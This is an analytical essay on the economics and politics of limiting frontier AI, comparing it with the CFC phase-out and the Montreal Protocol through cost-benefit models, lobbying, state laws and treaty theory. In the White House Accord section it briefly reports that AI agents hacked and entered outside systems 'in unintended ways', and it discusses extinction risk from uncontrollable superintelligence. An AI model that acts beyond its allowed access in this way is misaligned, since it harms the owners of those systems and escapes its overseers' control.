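In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. He starts by noting that Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of around 0.3%. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head.

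In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction within about ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for a decade, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output a year. In a third of the simulations, the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

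None of this relies on concern for future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending to prevent catastrophes.

A limit on AI is another way of paying for safety, and Jones's value of life gives a rough test of whether it's worth the cost. A one-year delay that left output permanently 1% lower would cost the average American about $850 a year, or $34,000 over 40 years. At $10 million a life, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by about a third of a percentage point. This estimate ignores any treatments that would arrive late. The delay's value depends on how much it reduces the risk, so a delay that only moved the same work to another country would be worth nothing, however great the danger.

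### When the danger grows with the benefit

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that a larger benefit can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology also does more damage if it goes wrong, whereas the discussion so far has treated the benefit and the risk as independent.

In the paper's example, industries decide when to switch to a new technology that has a 20% chance of containing a disastrous flaw. A flaw would take 20 years on average to appear. If it does, half of the industries using the technology cannot switch back, and they suffer damage worth one to five times what they produce. Each year without a disaster makes a flaw less likely, and after 20 such years the chance has fallen to about 8%. So the best course is to start with the least dangerous industries and add others as confidence grows.

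Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and nearly 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%. Adoption should be slower in the second case partly because the damage grows along with the technology, and partly because with faster growth more of the benefit lies in the distant future, so waiting gives up a smaller share of it.

Companies would move faster than this, because they bear only some of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology to cover the rest. In their example, an industry facing damage of three times its output would initially pay about 45% of its output in tax. At the higher growth rate, the tax would be more than 300%, which amounts to a ban.

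That jump is also a reason to be careful with the result. The model discounts the future at 4% a year, so damage that grows at 3.8% a year is hardly discounted, however far away it is. The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size, and the effect reverses when the possible damage is small, so that faster growth favours faster adoption. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. If they learn mainly from using it, some early use is worth the risk. Finally, the model concerns the adoption of a technology that already exists, whereas a superintelligence might be dangerous before any industry had adopted it.

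### Is there any benefit to forgo?

Some supporters of a ban think there is no need to weigh the benefits against the risks. Scher argues that an uncontrollable superintelligence would kill its own makers, unlike nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage over its enemies. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, applies this to governments in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), arguing that no country has an interest in anyone building superintelligence, "including itself". On this view, comparing Nvidia's market value with CFC sales is irrelevant, because a superintelligence that destroys its makers is worth nothing to them.

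The logic is sound if superintelligence would almost certainly be uncontrollable, and Miotti believes there is no technical solution in sight. But the other side disputes this, and someone who puts the risk at 1% still sees a 99% chance of an enormous benefit. Bostrom adds that even a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone.

But the argument can hold even if catastrophe is far from certain. With γ at 2 and no medical gains, superintelligence isn't worth building if the risk is above about 7%, even if success would bring unlimited wealth. If success would also halve the death rate, that threshold rises to about 30%. Miotti could therefore be right that building it is against every country's interest, even if control isn't hopeless.

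Limiting AI would still mean losing some benefits, because a training cap would also rule out many useful systems that fall well short of superintelligence.

### Why probability matters more than it did for ozone

The EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol's benefits to the United States were about 170 times its costs. Even if the agency had exaggerated the harm a hundredfold, the country would still have had reason to support the treaty.

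AI has no such margin. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a post by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that puts the chance of catastrophe below 1%. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Most of the cut-offs in the table fall within this range, so two people can agree about the economic benefits and the value of life and still reach opposite conclusions about a limit.

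More evidence could narrow the disagreement about ozone because scientists could measure the ozone layer and count skin cancers, but there are no past cases of human extinction to learn from. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts face a more basic problem because they can't list the large-scale harms they would need to assign probabilities to. It adds that analysts also tend to judge future dangers by past ones.

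Uncertainty isn't a reason to assume that the risk is low. A government that gives equal weight to estimates of 0.1% and 10% should act as though the risk were about 5%, since the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. However, there is no agreed way to decide how much weight each expert deserves.

### Pricing a catastrophe before it happens

One response is to ask insurers, who price disasters for a living, to estimate the possible losses. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2026) proposes that the US government do this for the most severe AI risks, as it already does for terrorism. The government backs up private terrorism insurance, and each year the Treasury writes a detailed scenario, which might include attacks on buildings and cyberattacks on data centres. Insurers then estimate how much they would lose.

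The exercise would replace some vague fears with dollar figures without waiting for a disaster. But it estimates the damage from a given event, not how likely the event is, which people disagree about most.

Catastrophe bonds could help estimate the chance of an AI disaster. Investors in these bonds earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* discusses using them for AI. If a one-year bond pays five percentage points more than a safe one, and investors lose everything in a disaster, they break even when the chance of disaster is about 5%. The implied chance would be somewhat lower, because investors also want a reward for taking the risk.

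Ordinary insurers already struggle with AI. According to EconoFact, they lack reliable data on large AI losses, and OpenAI was reportedly unable to buy as much cover as it might need. Extinction is even harder to insure against, because no insurer would be left to pay and no investor to collect. A market price could reflect only smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a country's banks. Governments would still have to judge how much such a disaster raises the chance of extinction.

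## How does an industry's economic weight change the domestic politics of limits?

A government that decides a limit is worth its cost still has to overcome opposition from the people who would lose money from it. The more they stand to lose, the harder they will fight. A big industry may not even have to fight, because politicians worry about what a limit would do to the economy. This protects AI companies far more than it protected CFC makers. But AI's effects on jobs and electricity bills have also created opponents that CFCs never had.

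### How size protects an industry

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few people with a lot at stake usually organise better than many people with a little. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $100 million each and save 100 million people $10 each. The public would gain $1 billion, twice what the companies would lose. But each company has $100 million at stake, so it hires lobbyists to fight the rule. Most citizens don't campaign for it, because an evening spent writing to a senator is probably worth more than $10 to them, and they would get the $10 anyway if other people did the writing.

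Companies are more likely to gain from campaigning against a rule when it threatens more of their value. OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding in September 2026 at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A rule that reduced this by 1% would cost the owners $14 billion. They could profitably spend $125 million, the amount one pro-AI campaign group raised in 2025, to make the rule just 0.9 percentage points less likely. DuPont's CFC business might have been worth about $3 billion in today's money, if it earned 10% on its sales and investors valued it at 15 times its profit. A rule that reduced this by 1% would have cost $30 million, so a $125 million campaign against it would have lost money even if it was certain to work.

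Governments may also protect investment when nobody lobbies them, as the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Market as Prison* (1982). Voters punish politicians for unemployment and slow growth. Both depend on how much private companies invest, and a government can't easily make a company build a factory that it expects to lose money on. If a new rule makes investment less profitable, owners invest less, without any plot or threat, and some people lose their jobs. Politicians know this, so they often drop a rule before anyone complains. CFC producers could have cancelled every planned plant without visibly changing American growth, whereas a similar collapse in AI investment would show up in the national figures within months.

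Governments and households can also come to depend on the money one industry brings in. This argument is common in writing about oil states and financial centres, though it has no single classic source. California's Legislative Analyst's Office estimated in 2025 that stock pay at a few big technology companies accounted for roughly a tenth of the income tax that employers withhold. About six in ten American adults own shares, according to Gallup, and AI companies make up a large part of the stock market. A limit that lowered AI share prices would therefore reduce the retirement savings of many people, including many who have no view on AI.

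The effect of these last two pressures is hard to measure, because they mainly keep politicians from proposing certain bills. It is also hard to tell whether a politician dropped a rule for fear of losing investment or because they thought it was a bad idea.

### Why American CFC makers changed sides

About two thirds of CFCs went into aerosol cans in the early 1970s, as Sherwood Rowland recalled in MIT Technology Review's *Remembering the Montreal Protocol* (2007). Shoppers and manufacturers turned against these cans before the federal government did. In 1975 the household-products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs. Other companies followed, which put as much as 25% of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC spray cans, and New York required warning labels on them. The federal ban of 1978 ended a market that was already shrinking.

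Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban. American producers therefore had less to lose from an international limit in the 1980s than they would have ten years earlier. European producers still had their spray-can sales, which helps explain why their governments resisted a limit for longer.

DuPont had less to lose, but it still opposed a limit at first. When the EPA proposed in 1980 to extend the rules to other uses of CFCs, the company helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against the proposal. The Alliance soon had little to do, because the public had lost interest once the spray cans were gone, new scientific reports predicted less damage to the ozone layer, and the Reagan administration disliked regulation.

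The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 brought the issue back. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found serious ozone loss in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted their conclusion that production should not rise. DuPont waited for the Alliance to announce support for international controls, then did the same in September.

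DuPont also had a commercial reason, because a cap would push customers towards its more profitable substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances between environmentalists and profit-seekers coalitions of "the green and the greedy". But DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years for the change, while the EPA wanted about ten.

DuPont's decision split the industry. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, writes that DuPont "single-handedly destroyed the hitherto united corporate front" against controls. He also describes how company strategy influenced governments after 1987. Britain's ICI moved quickly to HFCs, which don't harm ozone, while DuPont and France's Atochem also expanded their production of HCFCs, which do. European governments other than France then called for an early end to some HCFCs, and the United States, which had led the campaign against CFCs, became the more cautious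 of the two. Each side's position roughly matched what its companies were preparing to sell.

### Why CFC users didn't stop the treaty

The businesses that used CFCs had much more at stake than the producers, but most of them took no active part in the dispute until after governments signed the Protocol. Falkner thinks they were too diverse to act together, ranging from large electronics manufacturers to small firms that repaired refrigerators. This fits Olson's argument. Millions of people owned the country's air conditioners and refrigeration machines, and few had enough at stake to spend time on a treaty.

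According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the users' main concern was that new rules would make their existing equipment obsolete. They could accept a phase-out that let them keep their machines and buy different ones later. Partly for this reason, and partly because the owners were hard to organise, their large economic weight did not lead to strong opposition.

Companies that use AI are more politically active. In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives signed a letter asking the European Commission to delay parts of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, for two years. The signatories included AI developers such as Mistral, but also Airbus, the bank BNP Paribas and the supermarket chain Carrefour. In November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring and credit. Most of these rules would take effect as late as December 2027 instead of in August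 2026. The Commission said, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, but it also presented the change as a way to make Europe more competitive.

### Money and the growth argument in the United States

AI developers spend little on lobbying for companies with billions in revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Election spending is far larger. Leading the Future, a campaign group that wants light national rules in place of state laws, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group aligned with President Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

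Political money comes from both sides of the debate over AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

American officials often justify light regulation by pointing to growth. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In November 2025 Trump called AI investment a growth engine that state laws were threatening. David Sacks, his AI adviser, cited a report that AI investment accounted for half of American growth and warned that a reversal would risk a recession. Sacks was stating publicly nearly the same reasoning that Lindblom expected officials to follow in private.

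In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap", Quartz reported. He argued that a prize this large makes it hard for society to impose any restraint.

But Congress has not always accepted the growth argument. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, objected, and the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn with a defence bill and failed. In December Trump signed an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the order was much weaker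 than the House provision.

The 99 votes are a poor measure of support for limiting AI. Many senators wanted to protect children, musicians or states' rights, and no senator had to vote for a rule that would slow AI development.

### The laws that passed require disclosure

American states have passed several AI safety laws in spite of the industry's size, but none of those below sets a limit.

| Measure | What companies do | Direct power to block a model |
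|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | None |
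| White House Accord, September 2026 | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, all voluntarily | None |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document models, assess and reduce the risks of the most capable ones | The European Commission can restrict sales |

California and New York both considered banning the release of AI models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but neither enacted a ban. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, included the ban and would have required companies to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main stated objection was that it judged models by their size and cost instead of how people used them, but he also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A year later he signed SB 53, which has no such ban. New York's legislature put a similar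 ban into the first version of the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a final text without it. She also reduced the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

SB 53 could still restrain a company indirectly. If a developer commits in its published framework to holding back a dangerous model, California can fine it for breaking that commitment. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

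Economic weight is a plausible explanation for this pattern, but legislators may also start with disclosure because they don't yet know what to prohibit. New York's warning labels on spray cans were a disclosure rule too, and a national ban followed within a few years. Companies also object less to disclosure because it costs them little, so it could be either the most a government can impose on a large industry or a first step toward stricter limits.

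The European Union goes further. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide sales, according to The Next Web. The AI Act also bans a few uses, including some kinds of social scoring, in which authorities or companies rate people on their behaviour. These bans do limit AI, but companies give up very little money because of them, whereas the postponed rules would have affected banks, employers and manufacturers.

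### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies met Trump at the White House after AI agents had hacked outside systems in a series of incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". Its four layers are controls on AI systems, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

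The companies also promised to work to stop their tools from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways". They did not promise to slow down or refrain from building anything. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the audit reports or can punish a company that breaks its word.

The White House later added some deadlines. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by the end of January 2027. The deadlines make the commitments more concrete, but the commitments are still voluntary and concern how companies check their work, not how fast they develop AI.

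On the day of the Accord's signing, Trump promised not to "stifle" AI and repeated his support for building data centres quickly. The Accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, so it does not rule out a tougher approach. Basu reports that Amodei called the agreement only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Who proposed that the industry slow down?

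Some of the companies with the most to gain from AI have asked for a slowdown. People in the industry had been discussing the idea for months when Amodei's plan made the news in September 2026. Other company heads then supported his plan.

Anthropic proposed in early June that the leading companies find a coordinated way to pause development if necessary. OpenAI had argued for a different approach the day before (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In late July employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a request for government tools to slow AI down if necessary. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). Some signatories wanted more than tools. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race" (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum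 grows for safety slowdown*). By early September Pachocki was hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

Then, on 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
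2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei says that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk supported Amodei's call to slow AI development on the day he made it (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). The first step he proposed is a form of inspection. Only the second and third could produce a limit, and Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two and a half weeks later, the White House Accord included something like the first step but not the second.

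In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds its own successors. This would be a limit if Congress made it binding. He still thinks that stopping or pausing AI is neither feasible nor desirable. Others consider the plan far too weak. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *'State of emergency'*, that he wants an immediate and indefinite international moratorium.

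### Is Anthropic in DuPont's position?

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules for the same reason DuPont did. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's call for mandatory testing would lead to accusations that the company was trying to lock in its dominance. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

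A joint slowdown could be good business for AI companies. They spend much of their computing budget on developing the next model, largely because their rivals do. If they slowed down together, each could save money and keep selling its existing models, and the leader would probably stay ahead for longer. Amodei says that a coordinated approach would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Competition law normally forbids rivals from making such agreements among themselves, which may be part of the legal difficulty he mentions.

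In other ways Anthropic's position is much worse than DuPont's. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and it had substitutes to sell. Anthropic has no substitute for frontier AI, and it needs fast growth to meet its $895 billion of spending commitments. A strict cap on training could ruin it, though a mild slowdown might help.

CFC makers could supply the substitutes for their own product, which made it fairly easy to divide the industry and win part of it over. A government might get AI developers to accept a slower pace, but chip makers and data-centre owners would still lose sales. Nvidia would have even less reason than the developers to support a strict cap, because its customers buy so many chips for training.

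Amodei could be right despite his self-interest, just as DuPont's scientists were right about the ozone layer although their employer expected to profit. But self-interest is a reason to be careful about who sets the limit on the speed of AI development, since a leading company will probably prefer a limit that its competitors find harder to meet.

### What do voters want?

Most Americans would like AI to slow down. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September, 55% said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

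Olson would expect a majority like this to lose to a few rich companies, because most people who want AI to slow down don't care enough to do much about it. But Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged that in the November midterm elections the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring safety did well. It thought this made strong AI legislation much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. However, it also found that AI did not seem to decide many votes outside some local races. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so candidates the industry opposed may have won for reasons unrelated to AI.

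The votes on data centres are clearer evidence, because people voted directly on the question. CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict construction on ballots in 10 states on 3 November. Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. According to the news site Capital B, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents elsewhere complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

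With data centres, Olson's logic works against the industry. The benefits of a data centre go to AI users all over the world, while the people who live next to it get the noise and may pay more for power. These neighbours are few, know each other, and have a lot to lose. Before the elections, Trump responded that technology companies would make "massive contributions to communities", which would give the neighbours a share of the benefits.

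Job losses could create more opponents, who would be less tied to one place. Candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs in 2026, along with electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale. CFCs also harmed people, but the skin cancers appeared decades later, and no patient could trace one to a particular spray can. People who lose a job to AI or see their electricity bill rise notice quickly and have someone to blame, and there will be more of them the faster the industry grows.

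People hurt by the AI industry's growth don't necessarily want the kind of limit that would reduce the danger from frontier AI. A cap on training wouldn't help a call-centre worker who has lost a job to a model that already exists. A household worried about its electricity bill might be satisfied if data centres had to pay for their own power stations, but the industry could still train even larger models. Local bans on data centres do more to slow AI development, because they make computing scarcer and more expensive. But a company that loses a vote in one county can often build in the next one, or in another country.

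## How do larger stakes change what states can agree on?

A company that can't build AI in one country may build it in another, so a national limit on AI needs an international agreement. Governments reached one over CFCs. In the standard economic model of treaties, whether they can do so again depends on how the benefit each country gives up compares with the harm the agreement prevents. The larger stakes in AI make no difference by themselves, but they become a problem when governments have to punish countries that stay out or pay countries that hesitate.

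### The bargaining range

The bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Suppose countries A and B are considering a joint limit that would spare each $60 billion of harm. A would give up benefits worth $30 billion, and B would give up $50 billion. A would therefore gain a net $30 billion and B a net $10 billion, so both should accept.

If B would forgo $80 billion instead, it loses $20 billion by agreeing and will refuse. But A can offer a side payment, which could be money, technology or access to something B wants. Any payment between $20 billion and $30 billion leaves both countries ahead. If B would forgo $100 billion, it needs at least $40 billion and A will pay at most $30 billion, so no deal is possible.

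If every number in the middle case doubles, the acceptable payments run from $40 billion to $60 billion, a range twice as wide. So a more valuable technology closes the bargaining range only if its value grows faster than its danger.

### An agreement that enforces itself

A deal inside the range can still fail, because each country wants the others to do the limiting. No court can make a government keep a treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models how much such treaties can achieve.

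In the simplest form of the model, each of N countries decides whether to act, for example by giving up CFCs. Acting costs the country c and brings a benefit b to every country, including itself. If b is smaller than c, no country acts alone. Countries in an agreement also count the benefit to their fellow members, so k members will act if kb is at least c.

The stable number of members is the smallest k that passes this test. If one member left, the others would no longer find it worthwhile to act, and the leaver would lose the benefit of the whole agreement. With one more member, any of them could leave, save the cost of acting and still benefit from what the rest did.

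Here are two cases with ten countries and a benefit of 4:

| | Cost of 10 | Cost of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable number of members | 3 | 9 |
| Net gain to each member | 2 | 1 |
| Net gain to each outsider | 12 | 36 |
| Total gain | 90 | 45 |
| Total gain if all ten acted | 300 | 50 |

When acting is cheap, most countries stay out. Three join and capture 90 of a possible 300, and a fourth would reduce its own gain from 12 to 6 by joining. When acting is expensive, nearly all the countries join, and the nine that do capture 45 of a possible 50. Participation is therefore lower when there is more to gain. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett calls a similar finding depressing: cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would do the most good.

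If every payoff in the model is multiplied by 1,000, so that the cost is 10,000 and the benefit is 4,000, three countries still join and still capture 30% of the available gains. Only the ratio of cost to benefit affects the result, so in this model the trillions at stake in AI are not an obstacle to agreement on their own.

The exact numbers depend on the model's setup. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, describes a version in which countries choose how much to cut and each further cut costs more. Three out of ten countries join again, but they achieve only about 12% of the possible gain. In other versions, anywhere from none to all of the countries join. Across the versions, according to FAO, a self-enforcing agreement does little for the world's well-being when many countries are involved.

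Ozone came out so much better partly because the United States hardly needed a treaty. Sunstein reports an EPA estimate that the country would get about $1.4 trillion in benefits from cutting CFCs on its own, many times the cost. In the model's terms, b was far larger than c, and a country in that position acts whatever the others do. Developing countries had less reason to act, because many of their people had a lower risk of skin cancer and few owned a refrigerator yet.

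In this model, an agreement to limit AI is easier in one respect, because few countries matter. Suppose only the United States and China can build frontier AI. The rough estimate for an average American is that a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about a third of a percentage point. Suppose also that the same threshold applies in China, and that each country's delay removes 0.2 points of risk. Neither will slow down alone, but together they remove 0.4 points, which makes the delay worthwhile for both. Neither can free-ride, because if one leaves, the other has no reason to continue.

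This is probably the best theoretical argument for an agreement between the two countries. It depends on each noticing quickly if the other cheats, before the cheater has pulled too far ahead. A third country at the frontier would also weaken the argument, because in the model the two would slow down while the third carried on.

### When one builder could ruin everyone

The model assumes that every country's action helps a little, which describes CFCs reasonably well. But with superintelligence, a single builder might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that a country would gain 10 from building superintelligence, and that every country would lose 100 in a catastrophe.

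If catastrophe is certain, a country whose rival holds back would lose 90 by building, so it holds back too, and the agreement needs no penalties. But if the rival is building, the country loses 90 by building and 100 by abstaining, so it does better to build. Both outcomes are stable, and the problem is to get everybody to settle on holding back.

In a later paper on climate change, Barrett similarly found that if avoiding a catastrophic threshold is valuable enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement" and countries only have to coordinate.

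Now suppose each builder has only an 8% chance of causing the catastrophe. A country that builds alone gains 10 and takes on an expected loss of 8, so it comes out 2 ahead. If its rival is building, it still does better by building. So both build, and each ends up about 5 worse off than if neither had.

So the kind of agreement states need depends on how dangerous they think AI is. Scher and Miotti, who think superintelligence would almost certainly be uncontrollable, describe the first situation. A president who thinks the risk is a few percent is in the second, or sees no reason to slow down at all. Experts disagree so widely that a government could hold either view.

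### How the Protocol dealt with countries that stayed out

The Montreal Protocol changed the payoffs by making it costly to stay out. *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald 1989) describes the trade rules in the 1987 text. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members by January 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them from January 1993. They would next ban imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. They also had to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing any, which could have included televisions and computers.

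Members never adopted that last ban, because experts found it impracticable. They never had to impose the others, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), because the threat was enough. When Russia looked likely to break the rules in the 1990s, the other members hinted at restricting its trade, and this worked too.

Threats to cut off trade are often hard to believe, since a country that carries one out also hurts itself. But members of the CFC treaty had a selfish reason to carry theirs out. If CFC production moved to countries outside the treaty, members would lose the business and the ozone layer would be no better off. A trade ban protected their own companies from that loss.

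The sums were also manageable. A country of 50 million people using 0.3 kilograms of CFCs each per year would use 15,000 tonnes, worth about $34 million. If replacing CFCs cost roughly twice what they sold for, as the National Academies estimated it did worldwide, staying out of the agreement would save the country about $70 million a year. The threat of losing a few hundred million dollars of refrigerator exports would easily outweigh that.

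### Delays and payments for developing countries

The treaty also lowered the cost of joining for poorer countries. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year, roughly a quarter of the American level, could delay each control by ten years.

This wasn't enough for China and India. Neither had joined by October 1989, and McDonald thought they were waiting to see what help they would get. The following year, in London, governments created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. The Fund helped persuade China to sign, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). Contributions had reached $5 billion by November 2023, and the Fund had nearly $1 billion more budgeted for 2024 to 2026.

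That is about $150 million a year, shared among all the donors. The timing also helped. Developing countries did not face their first limit on CFCs until 1999, and the Fund had been paying for projects for years by then, so they did not have to give anything up in return for only a promise of money.

Barrett cautions that money can make a deal attractive to a reluctant country, but donors then face the same temptation to free-ride when asked to pay. In his view, the Fund mostly moved the problem from cutting rich countries' emissions to collecting their contributions. The contributions were easier to collect because the sum was small.

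### Why Britain held back

Britain's reluctance to limit CFCs in the 1980s illustrates how much even a small industry can influence a government's bargaining. ICI belonged to a European industry that depended heavily on exports. According to McDonald's figures, the European Community exported 111,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986, 30% of what it made. At the usual price, those exports were worth only about $250 million a year.

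Europe could also have cut its own use fairly easily. More than half of its CFC-11 and CFC-12 still went into spray cans, and McDonald thought the Community might meet the whole 50% cut just by ending that use, as the Americans had. But a limit on production also threatened export sales, and switching to a cheaper propellant at home would not replace them.

By March 1989 the British government was hosting an international conference on saving the ozone layer. ICI had by then announced plans for a factory to make HFC-134a, a substitute for CFCs. Britain's change of position also owed something to new evidence. In 1988 an international panel had reported ozone losses around the world that natural causes could not explain. But it was much easier for Britain to act on the science once its largest CFC producer had a substitute to sell.

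### Would the same penalties work for AI?

A penalty has to exceed what a country gains by staying out, so larger stakes require larger penalties. Suppose China could keep its output 1% higher by refusing to join a one-year delay. On an economy of about $20 trillion, that is worth $200 billion a year. The United States bought about $440 billion of goods from China in 2024. If it stopped buying them, China would lose only part of that, because it could sell some of the goods elsewhere and would save the cost of making others. If the loss were a third, which is a guess, it would be about $150 billion a year, less than China would gain by refusing.

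So even a complete American embargo might not be enough, and it would be very expensive for Americans. Barrett argues more generally that threats of punishment become less believable as the punishments become more severe. The Protocol's trade threat worked against a gain of millions of dollars, but the world's trade in refrigerators would not grow if that gain were 1,000 times larger.

A better penalty would grow with the value of AI. The Protocol threatened to cut non-members off from the restricted chemicals, and the equivalent for AI is advanced chips and the machines that make them. A country that stays out to build frontier AI needs large numbers of these chips, which are made by a handful of companies in a few countries. The threat of losing them would be severe for most countries but weaker against China, partly because the United States already restricts what China can buy, and partly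 because China is building its own chip industry.

### Who would need compensation?

If a limit on AI required compensating everyone, it would be unaffordable. Developing countries other than China produce roughly a fifth of world output. A one-year delay that left the world 1% poorer would cost them about $240 billion a year, nearly 50 times the total that donors paid into the Multilateral Fund in its first three decades. That is also more than the roughly $210 billion that rich countries gave in official aid in 2024.

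But a treaty wouldn't have to pay all of this to work. Most developing countries would lose the benefits of faster AI progress whether or not they signed, because the loss comes from American and Chinese companies slowing down. The treaty would need to offer incentives only to countries that could build frontier AI themselves or host someone else's data centres.

Negotiating between only two or three powers is easier for them but hard on other countries. China and India got help with CFCs because they could have built CFC factories and undone much of the progress. Many countries have no such leverage over AI. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* warns that the global South could take part in the AI transformation "on the cost side alone", supplying data, energy and minerals while infrastructure owners collect the gains. A limit agreed between a few powers might not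 change this.

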